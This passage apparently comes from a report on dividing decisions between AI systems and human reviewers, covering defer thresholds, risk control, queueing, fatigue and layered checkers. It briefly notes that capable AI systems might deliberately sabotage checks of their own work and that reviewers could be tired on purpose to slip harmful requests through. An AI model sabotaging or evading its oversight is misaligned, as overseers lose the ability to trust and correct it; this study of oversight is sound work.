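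Training improves a model in small steps, but a small step usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so the error count can't guide training. Mozannar and Sontag replaced the count with a smooth function and proved it *consistent*, which roughly means that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing the function also minimizes the combined system's expected error.

These methods need data on how people perform on all kinds of cases. An organisation that has only sent its riskiest cases to reviewers has no record of how they handle the rest. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a method that copes with missing expert answers and controls how the work is shared out. The available experts also change over time, which is the subject of *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

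### Keeping the error rate below a limit

Some organisations can't put a price on an error, or have promised a regulator or client to keep errors below a certain rate. They can start from a maximum error rate and look for the threshold that meets it. *Conformal risk control* does this using past cases whose correct answers are known.

Suppose the service in the running example wants at most 0.2% of its decisions to be both wrong and unreviewed, and it knows the right answers for 9,999 past decisions. For each possible threshold, it counts the past decisions that were wrong and scored below it. It adds one to the count, as if the next decision were also an error, and divides by 10,000. It then chooses the highest threshold for which the result is no more than 0.2%, which allows up to 19 such errors. If the next decision comes from the same source as the past ones, the chance that it will be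 both wrong and unreviewed is at most 0.2%. This holds even if the risk scores are badly calibrated, though poor scores will send more cases to review.

The guarantee becomes harder to keep when a system learns from its reviewers. Each update changes the scores, and the cases that people have answered are no longer a fair sample of all cases. CARE, the system in *Careful Judge* (October 2026), tries to learn and keep the guarantee at the same time. It handles a case as follows:

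1. CARE corrects the AI's answer and confidence, using past differences between the AI's answers and people's. It assumes that similar cases produce similar differences. If a driving system misjudged a pedestrian at one junction, for example, CARE adjusts its answers at junctions like it.
2. It tests the corrected system on cases that people have already answered. To avoid setting cases aside for this purpose, it trains several copies of the corrector, each without some of the cases, and tests each copy on the cases it hasn't seen. It gives some cases more weight than others to make up for the way they were selected.
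3. It sets a confidence threshold for the case at hand, which is higher where the copies disagree. If the corrected confidence isn't above the threshold, the case goes to a person.
4. The person's answer becomes the final decision, and CARE uses it to improve later corrections.

The paper compares CARE with a simpler method that sets a threshold on the AI's own confidence and never corrects its answers. The table shows results with a 5% error limit. The hate-speech row covers one of eight detectors tested.

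| Dataset | Decision | Sent to a person, simpler method | Sent to a person, CARE | Final error rate, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Will a car come within a second of a collision? | 50.3% | 26.6% | 4.4% |
| HateBench | Is this AI-generated text hate speech? | 54.0% | 21.5% | 3.7% |
| iSafetyBench | Does this workplace video show a hazard? | 57.1% | 21.7% | 3.8% |
| ASIMOV | Should a robot carry out this instruction now? | 90.5% | 50.8% | 4.8% |

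Across its comparisons, the paper reports 25% to 81% fewer questions to people. Much of the reduction came from learning. On the driving data, CARE sent 43.8% of the first 1,000 cases to a person but 25.6% of the last 1,000. Stricter limits required more human review. CARE sent 12.4% of driving cases to a person under a 10% limit and 74.6% under a 1% limit, where the simpler method sent every case.

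The tests used the datasets' own labels in place of reviewers' answers, and the labels for the driving data came from a more detailed simulation. The guarantee assumes that reviewers are always right. If reviewers in the running example caught only half of the 80 errors they saw, 40 would get through along with the 20 that nobody reviewed. The overall error rate would then be 0.6%, three times the 0.2% limit. The experiments also used computational shortcuts that the proof doesn't fully cover, and the average error rate was sometimes slightly above the limit. With the hate-speech detectors, it reached 1.02% under a 1% limit and 5.31% under a 5% limit.

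Even when the guarantee holds exactly, it is *marginal*, meaning that it applies to the average over all cases. If 90% of cases have an error rate of 2% and the other 10% have an error rate of 32%, the average is exactly 5%. If the second group is applicants from one country, the guarantee doesn't protect them from the higher error rate. It also doesn't mean that each decision has at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

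This problem appeared in the driving data. *Careful Judge* divides the cases into six groups according to what a low-compute simulation predicted. The simpler method exceeded the 5% limit in two groups, in both of which the simulation predicted no collision. The system's confidence was high in those groups, so its errors didn't go to review. CARE's error rate was between 3.0% and 4.5% in every group. That is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't cover error rates within individual groups, and the smallest group had only 53 test cases.

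An organisation that must meet a limit for each group can set a separate threshold for each one if it has enough past cases from that group. Under a 0.2% limit, a group with fewer than 499 past cases can't pass the test even with no errors, because 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past cases, is more than 0.2%. The method would then send the whole group to review.

### Testing the division of work with real reviewers

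*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a threshold with real people. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied how people and AI could jointly check the output of AI systems. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini was accurate. An AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of judgments that agreed with that verdict. Crowdworkers judged the same sentences, with about five or six ratings for each.

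The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and the crowdworkers' majority vote was right on 80.6%, so sending every sentence to the crowdworkers would have lowered accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the crowdworkers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Giving the crowdworkers those 280 sentences and the AI the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

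That gain is about 30 more correct sentences, and it took about 1,500 human ratings. At the speeds recorded in the study, each extra correct sentence took between two and four hours of people's time. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, which the researchers didn't try to estimate. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, so the threshold may work less well on new ones.

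In the next experiments, one group worked unaided and nine others saw different parts of the AI checker's output. Only one display clearly helped on the difficult sentences, raising the average person's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, but not its reasoning or verdict. People who saw the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or its confidence did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI had got wrong. In a further round with several ratings per sentence, people who saw only the evidence brought the overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because anyone from the earlier rounds could take part in this one.

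Later, with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Dividing the sentences by confidence still worked, with 90.3% accuracy overall. Jain and colleagues criticise earlier work on learning to defer for treating the human as fixed. In their study, the catch rate depended on what the reviewer saw on screen and how much practice the reviewer had. An organisation that changes either should remeasure the catch rate and recalculate its threshold.

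### Sending part of a case to a person

A reviewer may not need to look at a whole case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The researchers divided a review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity, and whether the evidence supports the claims. A language model scored all ten, and the researchers asked which ones a person should also judge.

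Their rule selects an aspect for human review when the AI's score leaves much of the human judgment unexplained and the unexplained part helps predict the paper's final score. A large gap between AI and human scores isn't enough. If the AI always scores clarity two points too high, a simple correction fixes the error and a person adds nothing. A person adds a lot when the AI gives nearly every paper the same score for originality while people's scores vary widely.

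The researchers measured how far each prediction was from the average reviewer score, on a scale from 1 to 10. With GPT-5-mini, predictions from the AI's aspect scores alone were off by about 0.70. Adding human judgments on three aspects reduced this to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 with human judgments on all ten. Two other models came within 0.013 of the full human result. Simpler rules for choosing the aspects did worse. With two aspects, choosing those where the AI and people seemed most likely to disagree added 0.08 to 0.14 to the error. Choosing by importance alone was often worse than choosing at random.

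Partial review lowers k, the cost of a review, but also lowers d, the catch rate. If it cut the cost of a review in the running example from $5 to $2 and the catch rate from 100% to 95%, the threshold would fall to about 0.2%. Reviewing the 9,000 safer decisions would then cost $18,000 and prevent $19,000 of losses, so reviewing everything would just about pay for itself. But Tan and colleagues don't claim to save any time. A reviewer still has to read the whole paper, which takes much of the effort.

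This study didn't question any reviewers either. A language model extracted the human judgments from existing reviews, and the score to be predicted came from those same reviews, which probably makes the results look better than they should. When one reviewer's judgments were used to predict other reviewers' scores, three aspects still gave 89% to 95% of the improvement from all ten aspects.

The rule also chose the same three aspects for every paper: evidence, originality and significance. A fixed checklist would have done equally well. The rule never chose ethics, which fewer than 4% of reviews discussed, because a rule based on variation can't detect a concern that comes up so rarely. Tan and colleagues recommend always having a person judge such aspects, which added one question per paper and barely changed accuracy. They also recommend a full human review of a random sample of cases,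 since errors in the aspects left to the AI would otherwise go unseen.

### When the AI might do better alone

If the AI keeps improving, fewer cases will be worth sending to a person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) argues that above some level of capability, an AI makes better decisions alone than a person who has its advice.

Their argument depends on a common mistake called *correlation neglect*, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. In one of their examples, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83%. But if the AI looked at the same X-ray as the doctor and reached its answer in the same way, its flag adds nothing. The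 chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who neglects the correlation will believe it is 83%.

In the model, a person and an AI estimate an unknown quantity, and each has some of the available clues. The *precision* of an estimate, which is one divided by its variance, grows with the number of clues behind it. Let H be the precision of the person's information, A the precision of the AI's, and B the precision of what anyone would know beforehand. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The average squared errors are:

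- person alone: 1/(B + H)
- AI alone: 1/(B + A)
- person with the AI's advice: 1/T + 2λA/T², where T = B + H + A

The second term in the last line is the penalty for overlap, which includes the harm from counting shared clues twice. If B and H are both 1 and half of the AI's clues overlap with the person's, the AI alone does better than the advised person once A exceeds about 1.41. With an overlap of a quarter, A must exceed about 2.56. When the overlap is more than half, a weak AI's advice makes the person do worse than they would with no advice. For these values of B and H, the advised person is never the best choice when the overlap is above 75%, and the AI should take over as soon as it does better than the person alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

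This result depends on the double counting. The paper shows that a person who combined the two sources correctly would never do worse than the AI alone. Experiments have found correlation neglect in several settings, but in the model people never learn to avoid it. A better display might also help. Amin and colleagues suggest separating what is new in the AI's advice from what the person already knows. The evidence-only display in Jain and colleagues' study partly did this by giving people evidence to judge instead of a second verdict to add to their own.

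Whether automation is inevitable also depends on what information the AI can get. The equations above imply, though the paper doesn't point it out, that the AI alone beats the advised person only if it has more than half of the person's clues. The exact threshold is ½ × (1 + H/(B + A)). If at least half of what a nurse knows about a patient comes from being at the bedside, and none of it reaches the AI, then in this model the AI alone never outperforms the nurse who has its advice, however well it reads the records. New sensors could change that, but they would also change the overlap, which the paper treats as roughly constant for a given field.

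A more practical objection is that the model applies one arrangement to every case, although an AI that is better than people on average can be worse on the cases above a well-chosen threshold. Jain and colleagues' AI checker was better overall than people, even people who had its help, so by the model's reasoning it should have worked alone. But giving people the 280 least certain sentences produced better results than using the AI alone.

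The model also ignores the time people spend on review, and including it would favour automation. It measures harm by squared error and assumes bell-shaped uncertainty, which suits an estimate that is somewhat too high or too low but not an action such as deleting a database, which is either harmless or disastrous. It assumes the AI's advice is honest, but Jain and colleagues argue that more capable systems might deliberately sabotage the checking of their own work. Such a system could do well on every past case, so a good record would not be enough reason to remove the reviewers.

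## Adjusting the threshold to workload, fatigue and change

With perfect reviewers, the threshold in the running example is 0.5%, and about 1,000 decisions a day score above it. If the service doubles its volume, about 2,000 will. Each review would still save more than it costs, but the team may not have time for them all. If reviewers catch every error in the morning but only half by late afternoon, the formula in the last section raises the threshold from 0.5% to 1%. Suppose a new version of the AI makes half as many errors, so that a decision scoring 0.6% on the old scale now has a 0.3% chance of being wrong. A service that keeps the old scores and threshold would then pay $5 for a review that prevents an average loss of $3.

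### When there are more cases than reviewers can check

Suppose the team can review only 500 cases a day. The riskiest 500 contain 60 errors and the next 500 contain 20, a slightly more even split than the one assumed earlier.

| Decisions | Errors | Error rate | Average loss prevented by one review | Net value of one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 500 | 60 | 12% | $120 | $115 |
| Next 500 | 20 | 4% | $40 | $35 |
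| Other 9,000 | 20 | 0.2% | $2.22 | −$2.78 |

The team should spend its 500 reviews on the first group. One more review would go to a case from the second group and gain $35, which economists call the *shadow price* of capacity. Each review therefore effectively costs $40, made up of the $5 for the review itself and the $35 lost by not using that time on another case. Dividing $40 by the $1,000 cost of an error gives a threshold of 4%, eight times the original.

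The service can also use the shadow price to work out what extra staff are worth. Reviewing the second group would add $17,500 a day, so it is worth paying up to $35 more than usual for each of those reviews. Once the team can handle 1,000 cases, more capacity adds no value, and the threshold falls back to 0.5%.

Unlike in the last section, a lower catch rate doesn't change the threshold here. It stays at 4% because a team with too little time should still choose the same 500 cases. If reviewers catch only half the errors, one more review prevents an average loss of $20 and is worth $15.

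An AI agent that has paused in the middle of a task needs an answer soon, so the service has to decide whether to send each case to review as it arrives. With a threshold of 4%, it might send 450 cases to review on one day and 560 on the next. If every decision could wait until the evening, the service could rank the day's cases and send the top 500 to review, without calculating a threshold.

### Waiting for a reviewer

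Uneven arrivals cause long waits even when the team has enough time on average. Suppose one reviewer completes 25 cases an hour, cases arrive at random, and the length of each review also varies at random. If *a* cases arrive each hour, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

1 / (25 − a) hours

At 20 arrivals an hour, the average time from a case's arrival to its completed review is 12 minutes. At 24, it is 60 minutes, so a 20% increase in cases makes the average five times as long. The reviewer is sometimes idle but can't save that time for a busy spell. With 24 arrivals an hour, there is so little spare capacity that a backlog takes a long time to clear, and with 25 it grows without limit. A team that can complete 500 reviews a day therefore shouldn't plan to receive 500 a day unless the cases can wait.

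Each extra case also delays the ones behind it. Under the same assumptions, it adds 25 / (25 − a)² hours of delay in total, including its own. The table shows how this changes the threshold if each hour of delay costs $1.

| Arrivals an hour | Average time per case | Total delay added by one more case | Effective price of a review | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 minutes | 1 hour | $6.00 | 0.6% |
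| 22 | 20 minutes | 2.8 hours | $7.80 | 0.8% |
| 24 | 60 minutes | 25 hours | $30.00 | 3% |

Raising the threshold sends fewer cases to review, which shortens the queue and lowers the price again. The service has to find the threshold that equals the resulting price.

The system also needs a rule for cases that arrive when the queue is full. It can delay the decision, block it or allow it without review. For a case with a 12% chance of a $1,000 error, allowing the decision costs $120 on average. If blocking a correct decision costs $200, as in the last section, blocking costs $176 on average. Holding the case for 16 hours until the next morning costs $16 at $1 an hour, which makes delay the best choice. At $10 an hour, delay would cost $160, and allowing the decision would be cheaper.

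Before the queue fills up, the organisation should decide for each type of decision whether new cases will wait, go ahead without review or be blocked. An agent's request to delete a database with no backup should wait, however long the queue is. A draft reply that an employee will read anyway can go ahead. Blocking suits requests that would be useless after a delay and would do serious harm if they were wrong. Where the law entitles people to a human decision, the organisation can't let an automatic refusal go ahead. It can also make room for a new case by releasing an older one without review. If the new case has a 12% chance of error and the older one has a 4% chance, the service loses less by releasing the older one.

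### Sharing cases between people and AI

The arithmetic so far assumes the error rates are known. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) developed a method that learns these rates while it assigns cases. An "agent" in their paper is a person or AI model that can take a case. The method's inputs are measurable features of each case and a target share of the work for each agent, such as 20% for a person and 80% for an AI.

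If each agent's accuracy on each kind of case were known, the best rule would be to subtract a fixed penalty from each agent's expected accuracy and choose the agent with the highest result. The penalty is again a shadow price, higher for an agent whose time is scarce. With one person and one AI, the rule gives the person the fifth of cases where their advantage over the AI is greatest. These may not be the cases where the AI is least certain, as the faint scan example showed.

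Since nobody knows the accuracies or prices in advance, the method updates its estimates after every case. A statistical model uses the result to revise its estimate of the chosen agent's accuracy. To set the prices, the method keeps a running count for each agent:

new count = max(0, old count + A − target share)

A is 1 if the agent got the case and 0 otherwise. The method then chooses the agent with the highest value of

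expected accuracy − 0.5 × count

Suppose both counts start at zero and the person gets the first case. The person's count rises to 0.8 and the AI's stays at zero, so the person gets the next case only if their expected accuracy is more than 40 percentage points higher. If the AI gets the next two cases, the counts are equal. After the AI has had four in a row, it has the 40-point handicap instead. The target is therefore a quota as well as a limit, and the person will sometimes get a case that the AI would handle better. An organisation that wants only a limit on human work would have to drop the AI's target, which the paper also tests.

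In one test, Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on medical images from one hospital and another on images from a second, then had the two share 2,000 images from a third. When each took half, the method's error rate was about 23%. A comparison method that had learned from all the test images in advance, and could give either classifier any share of them, had an error rate of 16%. Most of the other tests also used AI models as the agents. In one that used real human answers, a person and a neural network split the job of classifying noisy photographs. In every test, the method did better than assigning cases at random in the same proportions.

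Random assignment is a weak baseline, since any triage system with a useful risk score should beat it. The method also gets immediate feedback on whether each answer was right, including the AI's, but a triage service usually can't get this feedback for decisions that skip review.

Wu and colleagues also tried assigning cases in batches, using data on which bank customers would take out a term deposit. Batches of 100 gave slightly better results than assigning cases one at a time, because the method could compare cases before assigning them. Very large batches did worse because the method went too long without new results to learn from. A review team that can tolerate a short delay could similarly collect an hour's cases and review the riskiest.

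### Escalating less as the queue grows

A system that learns only from reviewed cases has to use reviewers' time to find out how reliable the AI is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents KL-PBD, a method for this situation. Its inputs are the AI's confidence in an answer, the number of cases in the queue, and the penalties for an error, a review and a delay. Confidence is measured by the agreement among 20 answers to the same question.

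For each question, the method compares the expected cost of accepting the AI's answer with the full cost of sending it to an expert, which includes the delay to other questions. The more questions are waiting, the more likely the AI must be to be wrong before the method sends another. In the main tests, an error cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and each waiting question cost 0.03 per round. One new question arrived every round, and the expert had a 35% chance of finishing a review. These figures imply the following thresholds for the last question of a run, when there are no later arrivals to consider:

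| Questions already waiting | Chance of error above which the expert gets the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 7 | 91% |
| 8 (queue full) | The AI's answer stands |

If waiting did no harm, the threshold would be 25%. Earlier in a run, the threshold is at least 31% when the queue is empty, because a new review may also delay questions that haven't arrived yet.

KL-PBD starts with no data on how often answers at each level of confidence are right, so it first assumes that they are all wrong. After each completed review, it adopts the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the results. This makes it send more questions to the expert early on. If it used the plain average instead, and the first three answers checked at some level of confidence happened to be right, it would estimate 100% accuracy, stop checking answers at that level and never correct the estimate.

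Saketos and colleagues tested two small Qwen models on school mathematics, harder mathematics and medical exam questions, with 100,000 questions in each run. They measured *regret*, the extra loss compared with a policy given the AI's accuracy from the start. A variant of the method with a less cautious rule for trusting the AI had the lowest regret for both models on all three types of question.

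The advantage depended heavily on how informative the AI's confidence was. Treating the confidence as a true probability worked about as well as the standard version of KL-PBD on the two mathematics sets, but on the medical questions it led to between 20 and 65 times the regret of the best variant. When all 20 of a model's answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. The benefit of watching the queue was clearest when the expert was slow. Watching it had no benefit when the expert finished every review before the next question arrived, because no queue formed.

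These tests used the dataset's correct answers in place of a human expert, so the simulated reviewer was slow but never wrong. The rule of letting the AI's answer stand when the queue is full also suits exam questions better than irreversible actions, because the model treats all wrong answers as equally harmful and so leaves out disasters.

### Escalating less as reviewers tire

Reviewers may become less accurate as they work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), describes FALCON, a method that accounts for this effect. Its inputs are the case and the number of cases the person has already handled in the session. Cases given to the AI don't change this count.

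Zhang and colleagues simulated people whose accuracy first rises as they warm up and then falls. If n is the number of cases handled so far and w is the number at which accuracy peaks, the accuracy up to the peak is

start + (peak − start) × (n / w)²

After the peak, it follows a curve that falls slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(s × (n − m)))

Here, s controls how steeply the curve falls, and m is the midpoint of the fall. In a session of 200 cases, one of the paper's example curves would start at 90%, rise to 100% after ten cases, drop to 85% after 75 and settle near 70%.

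FALCON learns when to give a case to the person through trial and error in simulated sessions. It earns a point for each correct final answer, whoever gave it. The designers also set upper and lower limits on how many cases the person should get. If the number exceeds the upper limit, a penalty on human review grows until the number comes back down, and another penalty pushes it up if it falls below the lower limit. These penalties work like the shadow price in the earlier examples, but FALCON can also save the person's effort for later cases in the session.

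The tests covered everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone and the emotions that photographs evoke. FALCON was about 0.9 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best of four methods that ignore fatigue, averaged over different divisions of work between the person and the AI. The table shows how its lead on everyday objects depended on the fatigue pattern. Each method had trained on the same pattern.

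| Simulated fatigue | Average accuracy, FALCON | Average accuracy, best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above 80% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps | 72.4% | 67.4% |

FALCON had an advantage in the test because the simulated people tired in the pattern it had been trained on. To check whether this mattered, Zhang and colleagues used a published curve of radiologists' performance over 100 readings, without retraining the system. FALCON still did best, but only the shape of the curve came from real radiologists, and the people were still simulated. The simulation also treats every case as equally tiring and lets people recover only between sessions. Counting cases can therefore misjudge how tired a real reviewer is, for example after ten difficult cases or a lunch break.

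### Tracking a reviewer's recent accuracy

Instead of assuming a fatigue curve, a system can track how well the reviewer is doing. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of earlier cases, to decide whether the expert or the AI gets each case. Its inputs are the current case and whether the expert's last checked answer was right. The second input is updated when the expert answers a case and someone verifies the answer, and it stays the same when the AI handles the case.

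Mou and colleagues compared this network with a standard method that ignores time and with a simpler version that has a separate rule for each position in the session, such as the tenth case or the fortieth. In one test, the task was to classify small photographs in sessions of 50. Simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. The table shows the combined accuracy of the AI and expert.

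| Annotator | Ignores time | Rule for each position | Network with feedback | Network without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern of the session. Feedback on the expert's answers added at most 0.36 percentage points, or somewhat more when the expert had an unexpected lapse. In the deepest lapse tested, it added 0.58 points for annotator 454. If reviewers tire in much the same way each day, an organisation could get most of the benefit by changing the threshold at set times.

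The researchers then replayed the annotators' real answers in their original order. The network beat the standard method by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers from each person, the smallest gain could be due to chance. This is better evidence than a simulation alone, because real people find some images harder than others. But nobody worked with the system live, so the test can't show how people would respond if it changed their workload.

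The method also did better than the standard one on chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts' changes in accuracy in those tests were partly or wholly invented. For the X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the pattern of a working week from a study of radiology trainees, then exaggerated it to make the differences between methods easier to see. The size of the gain on X-rays is therefore a poor guide to what a hospital should expect.

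Unlike a timetable, tracking depends on new answers from the reviewer. If the system stops sending cases after the reviewer makes several mistakes, it can't detect when the reviewer recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check. Someone must also verify the reviewer's answers, which takes more staff time. The resulting record could be used to monitor individual employees, so the researchers recommend using it only to decide where cases go.

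Sending fewer cases to a tired reviewer isn't always the best response, though none of these methods includes the option of taking a break or bringing in a colleague. Suppose 500 cases with a 4% error rate remain in the afternoon, when reviewers catch half the errors. Reviewing them that day costs $2,500 and prevents $10,000 of losses, for a gain of $7,500. If rested reviewers catch every error the next morning, they prevent $20,000 of losses. The reviews still cost $2,500, and 16 hours of delay at $1 an hour per case costs $8,000, so the gain is $9,500. Waiting is better by $2,000 if the team has room for the cases the next morning.

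### A simulation in which more review lets more danger through

If each review makes the next one less careful, sending more cases to a person could reduce the number of errors caught. Turan simulated this with the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. The simulation assumes that the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

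where n is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. The chance falls to 90% at the 30th action and 50% at the 50th, and stays at 20% from the 65th onward.

Turan then varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that the automated guard allowed or the tired reviewer missed.

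| Reviewer's capacity | Escalation rate that let the least danger through | Dangerous actions that got through at that rate | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The fewest dangerous actions got through at an escalation rate of 64% to 72%, not 100%. That was still far above the reviewer's capacity, with about 80 actions to review for a reviewer with a capacity of ten. The best rate was this high because a tired reviewer in this simulation still catches at least a fifth of the dangerous actions, while nobody catches the ones that the guard allows. Many dangerous actions got through even at the best rate because the guard was poor at separating them from safe ones.

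The result follows from the assumed formula. Turan chose the capacities, the two-point drop per action and the 20% minimum rather than measuring them on people. If the reviewer never tired, the simulation would let the least danger through when the reviewer saw everything. With a gentler decline, the best escalation rate could be closer to 100%. Turan says that the curve is a modelling result and that a study of real reviewers would have to come next. The 64% and 72% figures therefore shouldn't guide the choice of threshold.

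The result also depends on the order the reviewer sees the actions in. In the simulation, extra harmless actions do damage because they tire the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer saw the most dangerous actions first, adding harmless ones at the end wouldn't reduce the chance of catching the dangerous ones. Reviewing everything would then be safest, though it might still waste money. A service that checks applications in daily batches could sort them this way. A coding agent's actions usually arrive one at a time, and the agent can't continue until it has an answer, so a threshold matters more there. Someone who wants a harmful request approved could also tire the reviewer on purpose by sending many harmless ones first.

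### Relaxing the threshold after frequent approvals

Some systems adjust the threshold using only the reviewer's past decisions. AutoResearchClaw (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to take a research project through 23 stages, from an idea to a finished paper. Its SmartPause feature estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and pauses for the researcher's decision when that uncertainty exceeds a threshold. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher often overrides the system, and continues without pausing where the researcher nearly always approves.

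There is some reason to want fewer pauses. Liu and colleagues compared several fixed arrangements on ten research topics and scored the resulting papers from 1 to 10. Papers averaged 7.27 when a person contributed at six chosen points, 5.19 when a person had to approve every stage, and 4.03 with no human involvement. These averages leave out runs that failed to produce a valid paper, including two of the ten in the arrangement with six chosen points. Liu and colleagues also report the number of interventions inconsistently, giving both 6 and 19 for that arrangement and both 23 and 29 for approval at every stage. The comparison tested pauses that the designers had chosen in advance, so it doesn't show whether approval history is a good way to choose them.

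Frequent approval may mean that the system is reliable or that the reviewer isn't paying attention, and the rule can't distinguish between the two. For example, two stages might each have 1,000 decisions and a reviewer who never rejects a correct one.

| | Reliable system, attentive reviewer | Unreliable system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 10% |
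| Decisions rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 90 |

The rule would relax the threshold equally for both stages. At the running example's prices, the reviews at each stage cost $5,000 and prevent $10,000 of losses, so the stages also look alike financially. But an attentive reviewer at the second stage would prevent $100,000 of losses. Fewer requests might help the reviewer concentrate, but more decisions would skip review at a stage where one in ten is wrong. The uncertainty estimate may still trigger a pause for some of those errors, though not for the ones the system makes confidently. Only a rejection would make the rule tighten the threshold again, and the reviewer can't reject decisions that skip review.

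## Passing decisions through several tiers of checks

So far the running example has had one risk score and one group of reviewers, but many services put several checkers between a decision and its effect. A breast-screening programme, for example, can use software to choose how many radiologists read each mammogram. The share of errors the checkers stop depends on how good each one is and on the rule for combining their verdicts.

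Suppose two automated checkers catch 95% and 90% of wrong decisions, and a human reviewer catches 50%. If the service stops a decision only when all three flag it, the catch rates multiply:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 ≈ 43%

That is lower than the human's own 50%, because each checker can release a decision that the one before it flagged. If either automated checker can send a decision to the reviewer by itself, a wrong decision avoids review only when both miss it. The share of wrong decisions that reach the reviewer is then

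1 − (0.05 × 0.10) = 99.5%

A reviewer with a catch rate of 50% still stops only about half of these errors, and now has many more false alarms to read. The table uses the running example of 10,000 decisions a day, 100 of them wrong, and assumes that each automated checker flags 10% of the correct decisions.

| | Both checkers must flag a decision | Either checker can escalate alone |
|---|---|---|
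| Wrong decisions sent to the reviewer | 85.5 | 99.5 |
| Correct decisions sent to the reviewer | 99 | 1,881 |
| Cost of review | $923 | $9,903 |
| Errors stopped if the reviewer catches half | 42.8 | 49.8 |
| Errors stopped if the reviewer catches all | 85.5 | 99.5 |

Letting either checker escalate a case alone costs $8,980 more a day than requiring both to agree. It prevents an extra $7,000 in losses if the reviewer catches half the errors, which doesn't cover the cost, and an extra $14,000 if the reviewer catches them all. The two arrangements break even at a catch rate of about 64%. This assumes the reviewer is as careful with 1,981 cases a day as with 185, which is doubtful.

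The service could also let the automated checkers block decisions without a reviewer. This would stop 99.5% of errors but also block 1,881 correct decisions a day. That makes sense only if false alarms are much rarer than this or do very little harm.

### Shared blind spots

These figures assume that the checkers' errors are independent, meaning that the second checker is no more likely to miss an error because the first one missed it. In practice, checkers often fail on the same hard cases. Suppose the five errors in 100 that one checker misses are all among the ten that the other misses. The weaker checker then adds nothing, and the reviewer sees 95% of the errors instead of 99.5%, so five errors a day go unreviewed instead of one every two days.

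Partial overlap matters too. If the checkers' miss rates are m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of errors that both miss is

m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

If two checkers miss 5% and 10% of errors, they both miss 0.5% of errors when the correlation ρ is zero and 2.5% when ρ is 0.3, so even a modest correlation lets through five times as many errors. Where both checkers must flag a decision, correlation instead helps catch errors, because the share they both flag rises from 85.5% towards 90% as ρ increases.

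Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When the researchers used some models to grade others, a grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A model that checks another model's decisions could fail in the same way.

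How well tiers work depends on how often two models are wrong at once, whereas the 60% figure describes which mistake they make when both are wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often models are wrong together, using 568 forecasting questions. The errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, and the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from other research, so the comparison is imperfect, and forecasting probably exaggerates the problem because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, a company that buys its checkers from three vendors has no good reason to assume their errors are independent.

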